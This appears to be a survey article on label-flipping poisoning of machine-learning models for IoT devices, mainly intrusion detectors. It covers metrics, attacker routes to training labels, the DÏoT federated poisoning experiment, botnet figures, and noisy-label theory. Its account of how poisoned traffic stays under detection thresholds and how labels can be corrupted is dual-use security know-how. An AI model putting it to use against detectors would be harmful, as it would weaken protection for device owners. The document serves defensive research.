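# Label-Flipping Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in the Internet of Things

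## Machine learning on connected devices and what a flipped label is

Label flipping is an attack on the training of a machine learning model. The attacker changes the labels, or recorded answers, of some training examples without changing their measurements, for instance from "attack" to "benign", so that the model learns a wrong rule. Someone could attack many models this way in the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of networks of connected devices such as sensors, cameras, wearables and industrial controllers. Most of the research concerns intrusion detection systems (IDSs), which are software that classifies network traffic as benign or as an attack.

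An IDS can run somewhere other than the device it protects. In *Classification and Analysis of Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in IoT*, Abrishami, Dadkhah and colleagues describe models that run on the devices, on the gateways that connect them to the internet, or in the cloud. A small sensor has room only for a lightweight model, so heavier processing tends to happen on gateways or in the cloud.

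### From a camera's traffic to a labelled row

Suppose a smart camera at home streams video to a server. Its packets pass through the router, where software groups them into flows. The internet standard *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these properties are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol.

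Chaudhary and Maiti (2025), in *Flow-Based Detection and Identification of Zero-Day IoT Cameras*, did this with six commercial cameras in their laboratory. They built a router from a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and recorded the traffic on its Ethernet port. A free tool, CICFlowMeter, cut the recording into flows. The TCP protocol opens and closes connections explicitly, so a TCP flow runs from the opening packet to the closing one, but the tool ends any flow after 600 seconds. For each flow it writes one row of 84 values: 77 features, six identifiers (a flow number plus the five properties above) and one label. *rCamInspector* (2025) lists features that are measurements such as the flow's duration in microseconds, its bytes per second and the mean time between two packets.

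Software can compute 83 of those values from the packets, but the label has to come from another source. Chaudhary and Maiti ran one camera at a time so that they knew which one had produced the traffic, and they used the cameras' names as labels. For an IDS, the label is "benign" or "attack", or the type of attack, and the experimenters usually know it because they launched the attack themselves. In the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Tabular IoT Attack 2024*, a public dataset, labelling is the last listed step, after capture, simulated attacks, feature extraction and conversion to a table. For one botnet attack in the *IoT Network Intrusion Dataset*, researchers generated the packets on a laptop and then altered them to look as if a smart home device had sent them. The label on such a row records what the researchers did, and anyone who has only the row must trust that it is correct.

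Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) report in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that reliable labels are typically unavailable for network attacks and malware, so researchers rely on outside services that do not always agree. In *IoT Device Identification with Machine Learning*, Kostas and Kostas (2026) describe a light switch that communicates by radio with a bridge, which forwards the switch's traffic under the bridge's own hardware address. Labelling traffic by address gives both devices the same label. A deliberately flipped label therefore looks the same as an accidental error.

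Next comes training. Write $x_i$ for the features of flow $i$, $y_i$ for its label and $f_w$ for a model with adjustable parameters $w$. Many training methods look for the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer departs from the label. What flow $i$ really was enters this sum only through $y_i$. After training, the operator installs the model on the gateway or in the cloud. A new flow from the camera then arrives with its features filled in and its label blank, and the model supplies the label.

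### Poisoning, evasion and their relatives

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes it from evasion by the stage at which the attacker acts. In evasion, the attacker alters an input to get it past a model that is already trained and deployed. For example, an attacker can evade an intrusion detection system (IDS) by padding attack packets until the flow resembles video streaming, or poison it by getting earlier attack flows labeled benign in its training data.

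Label flipping is a poisoning attack in which the attacker chooses a set $S$ of training rows and replaces the label $y_i$ with another class for each $i$ in $S$, leaving all features $x_i$ unchanged. The flip rate is the share of labels changed, which is hard to interpret unless the denominator is stated. For example, if a training set has 10,000 flows, 600 of them benign, an attacker who relabels 300 benign flows as attacks has flipped 3% of all labels but 50% of the benign class.

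Three other kinds of poisoning come up alongside it:

- Feature tampering changes the measurements. In the variety that *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls feature impersonation, the attacker alters selected feature values to imitate benign traffic.
- Clean-label poisoning is feature tampering by an attacker who cannot touch the labels. NIST's example is malware classification, where anyone can submit a file but anti-virus software or another outside process labels it.
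- A backdoor is a pattern planted in the training data which the attacker later puts into an input to trigger a chosen error. Most backdoors change features and labels together, though Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, also describe one that needs only the labels.

Researchers disagree on how easily a defender can spot flipped labels. *Robustness Analysis* rates the difficulty of detection as low to moderate, compared with high for feature impersonation. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, call the flips notoriously hard to detect at scale. Both can be right, because the difficulty depends on what the defender checks. A program that checks measurements for odd values will miss the flips because the measurements are genuine, but one that compares each label with the labels of similar flows can look for mismatches.

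Attackers also have different goals. Some may want to ruin the model for everyone, so that its owner stops trusting or using it. Others want a specific error, such as classifying one type of attack as benign, and would prefer the model to work well otherwise so that nobody investigates. NIST classifies the first as an availability attack and the second as an integrity attack. It adds that label flipping may require a large percentage of poisoned samples to do general damage, while a few mislabeled samples can be enough to change a chosen prediction. General damage also tends to show up in the model's ordinary performance figures.

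Papers do not use these terms consistently, however. *BRFID* (2026), a study of intrusion detection across several clients, describes an attacker who relabels attack traffic as benign to lower the overall detection rate for attacks, and it classes this as an availability attack. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) calls the same design a targeted attack, which it defines as changing every example of a source class to a chosen target class. Classifying an attack by the errors the attacker wanted to cause is therefore safer than relying on the paper's term for it.

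### Three ways to train the model

In the simplest arrangement, the model's owner collects a dataset, trains the model on it once and deploys the result. An attacker can flip labels only before training. The owner has a fixed dataset to inspect and can hold back some rows to test the model before deploying it.

Other models keep learning from a stream of data. Nwokoye and colleagues describe online learning as updating the model with each new instance instead of retraining on a static dataset, within bounded time and memory and without storing or revisiting old instances. The argument for using online learning in an IDS is that traffic is too fast and voluminous for repeated retraining, and that it changes. Concept drift, a change over time in the relation between the data and the right answer, makes an older model wrong about current traffic. But online learning needs a continuing supply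 of labels, and a wrong label changes the model as soon as it arrives. Some designs do keep old examples in a replay buffer and retrain the model on them so that it doesn't forget what it learned. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that such a buffer is trusted at every future update, so a single corrupted entry keeps doing harm.

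Federated learning spreads the training over many clients, a client being a device or gateway that trains on its own data. The data stay where they are. A server sends out the current model, each client improves it locally, and the server combines what comes back. In the standard method, from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), the server takes a weighted average:

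$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client $k$ produced in this round, $n_k$ is the number of examples it holds, and $n$ is the total over all $K$ clients. Weighting by data makes sense when every client is honest, but it can give bad clients more influence than their share of the client count. If nine gateways hold 1,000 flows each and a tenth gateway holds 6,000, the tenth contributes 40% of the average. In the version of the algorithm in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), each client reports its own weight along with its update.

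A label-flipping client changes the labels of its local examples and then trains on them normally. The update it sends to the server may not look unusual; *AntiFLipper* (2025) notes that label flipping can produce updates of ordinary size. In model poisoning, by contrast, the client writes the harmful update directly. Not every federated system averages its clients' updates. The one in *BRFID* pools decision trees, 100 from the poisoned client and 200 from honest ones, so the attacker controls a third of the trees.

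### Measuring what a detector gets wrong

Take 1,000 test flows, 940 of them attacks and 60 benign, and an invented IDS that answers as follows.

| | Model answers "attack" | Model answers "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Attack flows (940) | 893 | 47 |
| Benign flows (60) | 12 | 48 |

A table of this kind is a confusion matrix. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here (893 + 48) / 1,000, or 94.1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 893 of 905, or 98.7%. Recall is the share of attacks that the model catches: 893 of 940, or 95.0%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

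$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to 96.8%.

A program that labels every flow an attack would be right on all 940 attacks, giving it an accuracy of 94.0%. This is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. The hypothetical IDS correctly classifies one more flow per thousand than this baseline.

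| | The IDS | Always "attack" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Precision (attack) | 98.7% | 94.0% |
| Recall (attack) | 95.0% | 100% |
| F1 (attack) | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Recall (benign) | 80.0% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | 79.4% | 48.5% |

F1 for the attack class does not help, because the useless program scores slightly higher on it. The difference appears only when the benign class is scored separately. Macro-F1 does this by taking the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, and Kostas and Kostas recommend it for this reason. However, the 60 benign flows then count as much as the 940 attacks, so a handful of them can change the result. Reporting the score for each class is better still.

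Many papers instead report a weighted average, in which each class counts in proportion to its size, so a model can again score well by always predicting the largest class. Nwokoye and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.942, a precision of 0.888, a recall of 0.942 and an F1 of 0.914 for one of their models before any poisoning. A model that always predicted the largest class would get the same weighted scores, to three decimals, on data in which that class makes up about 94.2% of the records.

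When most traffic is benign, accuracy can also hide the opposite failure, in which a model misses attacks. *Towards Lightweight IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives an example with 990 benign records and 10 malicious ones, where a model that labels everything benign is 99% accurate but detects no attacks. In the dataset used in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), 79.49% of flows are benign and some types of attack each make up less than 0.15%, so a model could miss every instance of one of these types and lose almost no accuracy.

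An attacker who wants one particular error can exploit this, so such attacks need a separate measure. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's target examples that the poisoned model misclassifies as intended. Suppose that 20 of the 940 attack flows are network scans, and that the IDS misses one of them when clean and 19 after poisoning. The attack success rate is 95%, but accuracy falls only from 94.1% to 92.3%, which an operator might attribute to normal variation.

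If the target is every attack flow, the attack success rate equals one minus recall, so the clean IDS in the example has a rate of 5% even without any poisoning. The attack success rate should therefore appear beside the clean model's error rate.

### Other tasks on connected devices

Most of this literature covers intrusion detection, but other tasks also pair measurements with a label. In activity recognition, a wristband or phone records motion, and the label names what the wearer was doing, such as walking or sitting. In malware detection, the example is a program and the label is "malicious" or "harmless". *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), an audit of training labels, cites a 2022 paper on label flipping against wearable activity recognition and a 2023 analysis by Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam of the same attack on malware detectors.

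In device identification, another such task, the label is the make or model of the device. *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (2021) tested this task with one, two or three malicious organisations, which made up 20%, 40% or 60% of the clients. Each poisoned between a quarter and all of its data, replacing the true device model with a randomly chosen wrong one. These flips make the classifier confuse one device with another, rather than mistake an attack for "benign" activity. That confusion matters when a network applies its security rules by device type.

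## How an attacker could reach the labels, and what is known from deployed systems

Researchers usually flip labels by editing a file they already have. An attacker outside the laboratory must first gain access to that file or to the process that assigns its labels. Connected devices offer six plausible routes, which differ greatly in how many labels an attacker could change.

| Route | What the attacker must control | Flips it allows | Labels within reach |
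|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling as a crowdsensing contributor | One or more user accounts | Any, on the accounts' own submissions | The accounts' share of submissions |
| Deceiving an automatic labelling rule | The traffic that the rule examines | Any confusion the rule can make | Rows from the attacker's devices |
| Sending attack traffic during a baseline period | An infected device on the network | Attack to benign | As much traffic as escapes the screening |
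| Abusing user feedback | An account that can answer alerts | Mostly attack to benign | The alerts that the account answers |
| Taking over a federated client | A device or gateway that trains | Any, on local data | All of that client's labels |
| Editing the stored dataset | Permission to change the data | Any, on any row | Up to all of them |

### Contributors and automatic rules

In mobile crowdsensing, an organiser collects measurements from many people's phones or wearables, and the contributors often supply the labels too. Suppose a city asks cyclists to record their phone's vibrations and tap the screen at each pothole. A resident who wants their own street resurfaced can ride along it and tap where the road is smooth, which attaches false labels to genuine vibration data. One cyclist among a thousand controls roughly 0.1% of the city's labels but may supply most of those for a quiet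 street, and extra accounts raise both figures. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, expect real attackers to control only some of the data sources, because compromising all of them may be infeasible or too expensive.

No contributor labels the traffic at a gateway, so software has to assign labels by rule. *DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) describes an IDS for homes and small offices that takes 30 minutes to assign a new device to a type, meaning a family of similar devices from one manufacturer, and gets the type right 98.2% of the time. The device's traffic then helps train the model of normal behaviour for that type, and no person checks the assignment. A device that imitated a smart plug for half an hour might therefore contribute to the smart-plug model afterwards. The 98.2% figure is for honest devices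 and does not measure how well the rule handles a device built to fool it. Cruder rules are easier to fool. If software labels traffic by hardware address, as in the light-switch example from Kostas and Kostas, an attacker only has to copy the address.

### Attack traffic in the baseline

An attacker could also poison a system that trains without labels, such as DÏoT. It records how devices normally behave and raises an alarm when later traffic departs from that baseline. Because DÏoT treats everything in the recording as benign, attack traffic that gets into it has the same effect as an attack-to-benign flip, although the attacker adds a row to the data instead of relabelling an existing one.

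In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020) tested a poisoning attack on DÏoT, a federated intrusion detection system for IoT devices. Their attacker knows how the detector works and controls some infected devices, but no gateways. The detector estimates how probable each packet is, given the packets before it, and treats a packet as anomalous if the probability is below 1%. It raises an alarm only when anomalous packets exceed a set fraction of a window of consecutive packets. This tolerance prevents false alarms from ordinary noise, but it also lets an attacker send some malicious packets without raising an alarm.

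To measure how much malicious traffic could go undetected, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of it into 7,688 windows of data from five types of device. On average, the detector flagged the malicious traffic only when it reached 36.7% of the benign traffic, or about 27% of the total.

They then simulated 100 gateways, each with about 3,000 packets from a weather station. At 20% of the gateways, an infected device added attack traffic equal to 35% of the benign traffic. The resulting model accepted all the attack traffic as normal. If each infected device added its packets to the usual 3,000, the attacker supplied 21,000 of 321,000 packets, or 6.5% of the training data. The attack did not fully succeed when 5% or fewer of the gateways had an infected device.

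The experiment shows that an attacker can poison this kind of detector without tampering with a label or a gateway, but it is weaker evidence of how often anyone could do so. The malicious traffic came from one malware family, Mirai, and the 100 gateways were simulated. An attacker who had to break into homes one at a time would also find it hard to get an infected weather station into a fifth of the participating homes.

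Screening requires a trained detector, and DÏoT starts without one, so its first recording is unscreened. Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues therefore assume that manufacturers ship clean devices and that attackers need time to find and exploit a vulnerability, which leaves a period of legitimate traffic to learn from. *Federated Learning for Internet of Things* (2021), which also puts its detector on the home router, similarly assumes that devices may be vulnerable but are not compromised at the start.

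At least one manufacturer has broken that assumption. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Videostrong, a maker of Android set-top boxes, deliberately built a backdoor that enrolled more than 1.3 million boxes in a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. (Backdoor here means hidden access to a device, not a pattern planted in training data.) Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the malware loaded when the owner first started the box, and that telehealth devices, karaoke machines and digital signs also carried it.

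A baseline recorded from such a box could contain malicious traffic from the start. Pooling data from many homes would not dilute that traffic much, because DÏoT pools data by device type, and every box of one type may have the same backdoor. The simulated attacker needed 20% of gateways, but here nearly all of them could contribute poisoned data without anyone breaking into them. The poisoning could even be unintentional, because the detector would learn to treat malicious traffic as normal even if the malware were there only to commit advertising fraud.

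### Feedback, federated clients and stored data

Some systems ask users whether an alarm was right and use the answers for retraining. For example, a home security app might show a "false alarm" button with each alarm. An attacker who has the owner's password can press the button after every real attack, changing the label from attack to benign. If the app also lets users report missed attacks, the attacker can flip labels from benign to attack as well. An attacker without the password might instead set off dozens of harmless alarms a day, which could teach the owner to dismiss every alarm and unknowingly flip the labels of real attacks. Users give feedback on few training examples, so only a small share of all labels is within reach, but these examples are the ones the detector flagged as suspicious, which an attacker most wants relabelled.

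An attacker who takes over a federated client can change all of its labels. *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021) warns that this is easy. The attacker then controls the client's share of the training examples, and has more influence than that share if the client can overstate its weight in the aggregation.

*Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* describes a way for a client to flip labels for a class it has never seen, from a 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues. The attacker trains a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to imitate real data, until it can clone private data. The attacker then mislabels the imitations and trains on them.

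An attacker who has captured a client could write a harmful update directly, so flipping labels makes limited use of that access. Label flipping makes more sense for an attacker who can alter the data on a device but not its training software, or who wants the update to come from an ordinary training run. *Evaluating Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Things* (2021) suggests admitting only devices that behave as intended, but that check would have to cover a device's data as well as its network behaviour. Experiments on federated training differ on how many clients an attacker could realistically control.

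An insider who can change the stored dataset, or a supplier who provides it, has the widest access to the labels. *Roadmap of Adversarial Machine Learning in Internet of Things-Enabled Security Systems* (Harbi, Medani and colleagues, 2024) describes label modification as the method of an adversary who cannot inject new inputs but can change the labels of existing data. That description fits a database administrator better than a botnet operator. The paper also notes that systems linking computers to physical equipment usually send their training data over open channels, so someone might edit the data in transit.

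Labels are expensive, so some developers get them from outside suppliers. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cina, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of developers who download malware labels from vendors such as VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files. A dishonest or hacked supplier could change any label before the developer received it.

Flipping a random 30% of the labels in a benchmark dataset in effect simulates this insider or supplier, whatever attacker the paper's introduction describes. The other routes would concentrate the flips in particular devices, users or periods. The route also affects which remedies work. Cina and colleagues recommend letting only trusted people modify training data and recording who changed what. Those measures could stop or expose someone who edits a database, but they would not help when a gateway working as intended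 records an infected camera's traffic as normal.

### Tampering with the sensor instead

An attacker who can reach a sensor but not the labels may still produce a similar result. Baracaldo and colleagues imagine a regulator that puts chemical sensors around factories and trains a model on their readings and overall air quality data to learn which chemicals make the air worse. The manager of a polluting factory waits for a day when the air is expected to be very good, then releases the harmful chemical beside the sensor.

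The sensor correctly reports a high concentration, and the record of good air is also correct. The manager has changed a feature, so this is not label flipping. But the training set now pairs a high concentration with good air, the same row an attacker would get by relabeling a polluted day from "bad" to "good", and the model learns the same false association from either. A defender who checks labels against an independent record of air quality would catch the flip but miss the manager's tampering.

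A small simulation by the same researchers shows how far such pairs can shift a model's decision boundary. They generated 200 legitimate points with one feature, where the more likely answer changes from 0 to 1 as the feature passes zero. They added 40 points with a feature value of 5 and 40 with a value of 2.5, all labeled 0. Under the true rule, a point at 5 has a 99.3% chance of being a 1. After training on part of this mixture, the model's boundary was at 4.54 instead of near zero, so it gave the wrong answer for most values between zero and 4.54. The points have the same effect whether an attacker changed the label of a genuine reading or caused a false reading to be paired with a genuine label.

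### Why connected devices are exposed

Most of the routes above also exist for other kinds of machine learning, but connected devices are easier to take over, and more of their training runs unattended.

Many IoT devices are cheap products that their makers rushed to market. Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues point out that many cannot update automatically and that others wait a long time for their manufacturers' patches, so attackers can keep using old vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026), in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, reports that a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys equipment still appeared in the traffic that the security company Zscaler blocked. The two device types are routers and cameras. Zscaler's figures describe attacks on its own customers, so the 93% may not hold for homes, but the prominence of routers is a problem for detectors such as DÏoT, which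 run on the router and rely on it being safe. DÏoT's designers suggest protecting the router with special hardware that lets others verify its software remotely.

Physical access also gives attackers an opening. Unauthorized people can reach a sensor on a factory fence or a lamp post, or alter the air or light around it. Attackers can also bring their own devices. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues assume that the attacker can connect such devices to the gateways, which may require only the wifi password in a shared office or rented flat.

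The devices also belong to many different people. A simple sensor produces little traffic, so a model trained on data from one home would learn slowly, and developers pool data from many homes instead. Each owner then depends on the security of strangers' devices, and no single organisation can vouch for all the devices. Low traffic also means that an attacker needs to add few packets. In the weather-station simulation, an infected device reached the attacker's target by adding only about 1,050, which malware could easily send.

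Retraining gives an attacker more than one attempt. DÏoT retrains repeatedly as more data arrive, either routinely or until the model stops improving, without human intervention. This design makes sense because new devices and attacks appear faster than people could label them, and because private traffic never has to leave the home. But it also means that nobody checks the training data, where a person might notice something suspicious, such as a weather station scanning the internet.

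### How many devices attackers already control

Recent figures on hijacked devices come from the companies and agencies that tried to shut the networks down. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* describes U.S. action against four botnets in March 2026. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a target with traffic at once. Google acted against XCPE and also sued the operators of another botnet, BadBox 2.0 (*We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet*, 2025). *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) and *Aisuru botnet*, both from the internet company Cloudflare, estimate the size of the Aisuru botnet.

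| Network | Estimated devices | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad together | More than 3 million | March 2026 | U.S. Justice Department |
| Aisuru alone | 1 to 4 million | Third quarter of 2025 | Yoachimik and Pacheco |
| Aisuru alone | About 500,000 | Autumn 2025 | Cloudflare |
| BadBox 2.0 | More than 10 million | July 2025 | Google |
| XCPE | More than 1.3 million | November 2026 | Google |
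| Criminal affiliates of XCPE | At least 10 million more | November 2026 | Google |
| NetNut, which rents out other people's connections | At least 2 million | 2026 | Google |

These numbers are rough. One company's estimates for Aisuru differ by a factor of up to eight, and Google calls sizing networks like NetNut extremely challenging. The rows cannot simply be added together, because operators buy capacity from one another and one device can carry several kinds of malware. The takedowns have not ended the problem. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second, but it also saw new IoT botnet variants.

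An attacker may not have to infect any devices, because the operators of the four botnets sold access to other criminals. Yoachimik and Pacheco put the price of renting part of Aisuru at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Devices behind a home router may not be safe either. The U.S. Justice Department alleges that two of the four botnets, KimWolf and JackSkid, targeted devices that a firewall traditionally shields from the internet.

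Still, the worldwide size of a botnet is a poor guide to the share of any one model's training data that it could corrupt. Three million infected devices across many countries and brands might include very few of the weather stations that feed a particular detector, far below the 5% at which the simulated attack stopped working fully. A smaller botnet made of one manufacturer's products could supply nearly all the data for that product. The 1.3 million XCPE boxes are therefore more worrying for poisoning than the larger totals in the table. But their operators had easier ways to profit, advertising fraud and renting out victims' internet connections, neither of which requires deceiving a model.

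### What has happened to deployed systems

Most known cases of poisoning in deployed systems come from consumer internet services. Cina and colleagues say several sources confirm that poisoning already happens in practice. One of their two examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with users. Some users taught it to make offensive statements. Baracaldo and colleagues recount that Microsoft withdrew it after 16 hours. Tay's users supplied bad examples but did not change any labels.

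The other example is closer to label flipping. A group of extremists posted pictures of portable ovens on wheels online with the caption "Jewish baby strollers", so that Google's image search would return them. The pictures were genuine, but the captions, which served as labels, were false. However, the target was a set of search results, and the episode does not show whether any model learned a wrong rule.

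The clearest case is Gmail's spam filter. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that groups of spammers had reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is label flipping through a deployed system's feedback channel, and it leaves the messages unchanged. Cina and colleagues open their article with a different, hypothetical attack, in which a competitor sends spam containing a company's name until the filter discards the company's real emails. That attacker manipulates the words in the messages, which are correctly labelled as spam.

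MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, includes a case from malware detection. Someone used a program to produce many variants of one piece of ransomware and uploaded them to a virus-sharing platform. Some variants no longer ran but still received the original family's label. A detector trained on those labels would have learned from harmless files marked as ransomware, even though no one had edited a label.

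None of these four cases involves a model for connected devices. Baracaldo and colleagues also used Tay as their real example and wrote that "we can imagine similar attacks in IoT applications". The routes described above are therefore possibilities that follow from how the systems work and are supported by experiments, while the four cases show only that people exploit similar openings elsewhere. A successful attack on a home gateway might also leave little evidence, because a detector that has learned to treat malware as normal raises no alert. Gmail, by contrast, has a security team that watches for bursts of suspicious reports.

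Surveys of people who work with machine learning are better evidence of what they fear than of how often attacks happen. Cina and colleagues cite *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) as finding that companies fear data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning. That study interviewed 28 organisations, so a few different answers could have changed the ranking, and the organisations' fears may have reflected famous incidents such as Tay. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks that had occurred as well as attacks that worried them. Neither study was about connected devices or separated label flipping from other kinds of poisoning, so they don't show how often label-flipping attacks occur in the Internet of Things.

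### How much power to give the attacker

Because the record is so thin, researchers have to make their own assumptions about what an attacker can do, and they disagree about how much power to give the attacker. Cina and colleagues, including the early poisoning researchers Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, argue that some threat models are impractical. Their main example is an attack that requires control of the whole training set, whereas a realistic attacker is likely to control only a few samples.

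They make a related complaint about label flipping that aims to ruin a model's general performance. Flipping more labels does more damage, but it requires a lot of control over the data, and many mislabelled samples may make the owner suspicious. An attacker needs fewer flips if they also distort the features of the flipped samples, but this takes a lot of computation for modern models. The article lists Biggio's own 2012 attack among those that take too much computation to use against large models.

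The usual reply is that a security test should assume the worst, because defenders cannot choose their attackers and an attack that looks impractical today may become practical later. In 2018, anyone who accepted DÏoT's assumptions would have found a botnet of set-top boxes infected at the factory far-fetched. A model that withstands an attacker who can flip any 20% of its labels will also withstand one who can reach only some of them, so the strong test covers many weaker attackers.

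Cina and colleagues accept part of this reply. They want researchers to test defences against attackers who know exactly how the defence works, rather than rely on the attacker's ignorance. The two positions are compatible if knowledge is treated separately from control. One determined person can learn how a system works by reading published designs, taking its software apart or studying it for months, but controlling data takes further effort or money for each device, account or row. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the attacker knows everything but can change only a limited amount of data. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues did roughly this. Their attacker had full knowledge of the detector but no access to the gateways, and had infected devices in fewer than half of the homes.

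In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse and colleagues compared the assumptions of the most studied attacks with the working conditions of 271 practitioners. Every threat model applied to at least one practitioner, but research often assumed that attackers had information they could seldom get in practice. This may make such attacks less likely, but relying on the information staying secret is still risky, because a defence that fails once an attacker learns how it works may fail permanently.

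Assuming a strong attacker is most useful for showing that a defence holds. If a model collapses after an attacker flips half of its labels, that is weak evidence of risk in practice, because hardly anyone except an insider or a supplier could flip that many, and they could also delete the dataset. Random flips at that rate are also not the worst case, because an attacker with that much control could do more damage by choosing which labels to flip.

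## What theory says about wrong labels

The damage from a given number of flips depends on which labels they hit, even when the learner is perfect. An ideal IDS with unlimited training data would learn exactly what share of flows with features $x$ is labeled "attack", and would raise an alarm when that share exceeds one half. With correct labels, this share equals $h(x)$, the true probability that a flow with features $x$ is an attack, and no other rule makes fewer mistakes. A burst of short connections might come from a scan or from a camera trying to reconnect, so $h(x)$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

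### Random and one-directional flips

Suppose that random flips change each label with probability $r$. A flow then has the label "attack" either because it is an attack and kept its label, or because it is benign and lost it:

$$(1-r)\,h(x) + r\,\big(1-h(x)\big) = (1-2r)\,h(x) + r.$$

Subtracting one half from the right-hand side gives $(1-2r)\big(h(x)-\tfrac12\big)$. If $r$ is below one half, the first factor is positive, so the new share exceeds one half exactly where $h(x)$ does, and the ideal IDS makes the same decisions as before.

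Now suppose that the attacker relabels a share $r$ of the attacks as benign and leaves the benign flows alone. The share labelled "attack" becomes $(1-r)h(x)$, and the IDS raises an alarm only where

$$h(x) > \frac{1}{2(1-r)}.$$

At $r = 0.3$ the right-hand side is 0.714, so a flow whose probability of being an attack is between 0.5 and 0.714 no longer sets off an alarm and is classified as benign.

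Take 1,000 similar flows, of which 650 are attacks.

| Training labels | Labels changed | Flows labelled "attack" | Verdict on such flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 650 | Attack |
| Random flips of 30% of all labels | 300 | 560 | Attack |
| Flips of 30% of attack labels to benign | 195 | 455 | Benign |

The attacker who only relabels attacks as benign changes fewer labels than random flipping does and still reverses the prediction. The random flips also relabel 195 attacks as benign, but they relabel 105 benign flows as attacks, which keeps the number of flows labeled as attacks above 500.

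Unless the flip rate is high, one-directional flips change the classification of ambiguous flows only. When $h(x) = 0.65$, the classification changes once the attacker has relabelled 23% of the attacks. At $h(x) = 0.9$ it takes 44%, and at $h(x) = 1$, where every flow is an attack, it takes more than half. The same flip rate can therefore affect two datasets very differently if the features separate the classes well in one but not in the other.

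Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give the general rule. If $a$ is the flip rate among attacks and $b$ the flip rate among benign flows, with $a + b < 1$, the ideal classifier raises an alarm where

$$h(x) > \frac{\tfrac12 - b}{1-a-b}.$$

Equal rates bring the threshold back to one half. Setting $b = 0$ gives the one-directional formula above.

### Moving the threshold back

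One-directional flips multiply every $h(x)$ by the same number, so the flows keep their order from most to least suspicious. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that flips that depend only on the class move the threshold without changing the ranking.

A defender who knew the flip rates could therefore undo the damage by changing the threshold. Natarajan and colleagues show that the corrected threshold for the share labelled "attack" is $(1-a+b)/2$, which is 0.35 when the attacker has flipped 30% of the attack labels. The share for the 1,000 flows above is 0.455, which exceeds 0.35, so they would trigger the alarm again.

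But a defender usually doesn't know what fraction of the labels an attacker has flipped. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that, in most problems with flipped labels, the data alone do not determine the best decision rule. Natarajan and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by cross-validation, trying several values on held-out data. Given the 2023 result, that looks safe only if some of the held-out labels are trustworthy.

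A defender who cares about both classes equally can instead minimise balanced error, the average of the error rates on attacks and on benign flows. To do this, the IDS raises an alarm wherever the share of flows labelled "attack" exceeds that share in the whole training set. If the attacker relabels 30% of all attacks, both shares shrink by 30%, so the comparison gives the same result. Menon and colleagues prove that this works without knowing the flip rates, and they find almost no other measure with the same immunity. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign flow, is one exception. A paper that reports only AUC might therefore find little damage from class-wide flips, even though the same detector with an ordinary threshold misses many attacks.

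All of these repairs assume that, within a class, the attacker flips labels without regard to the examples' features. An attacker who relabels one camera's scans changes $h(x)$ only for those scans, and no single threshold can correct that.

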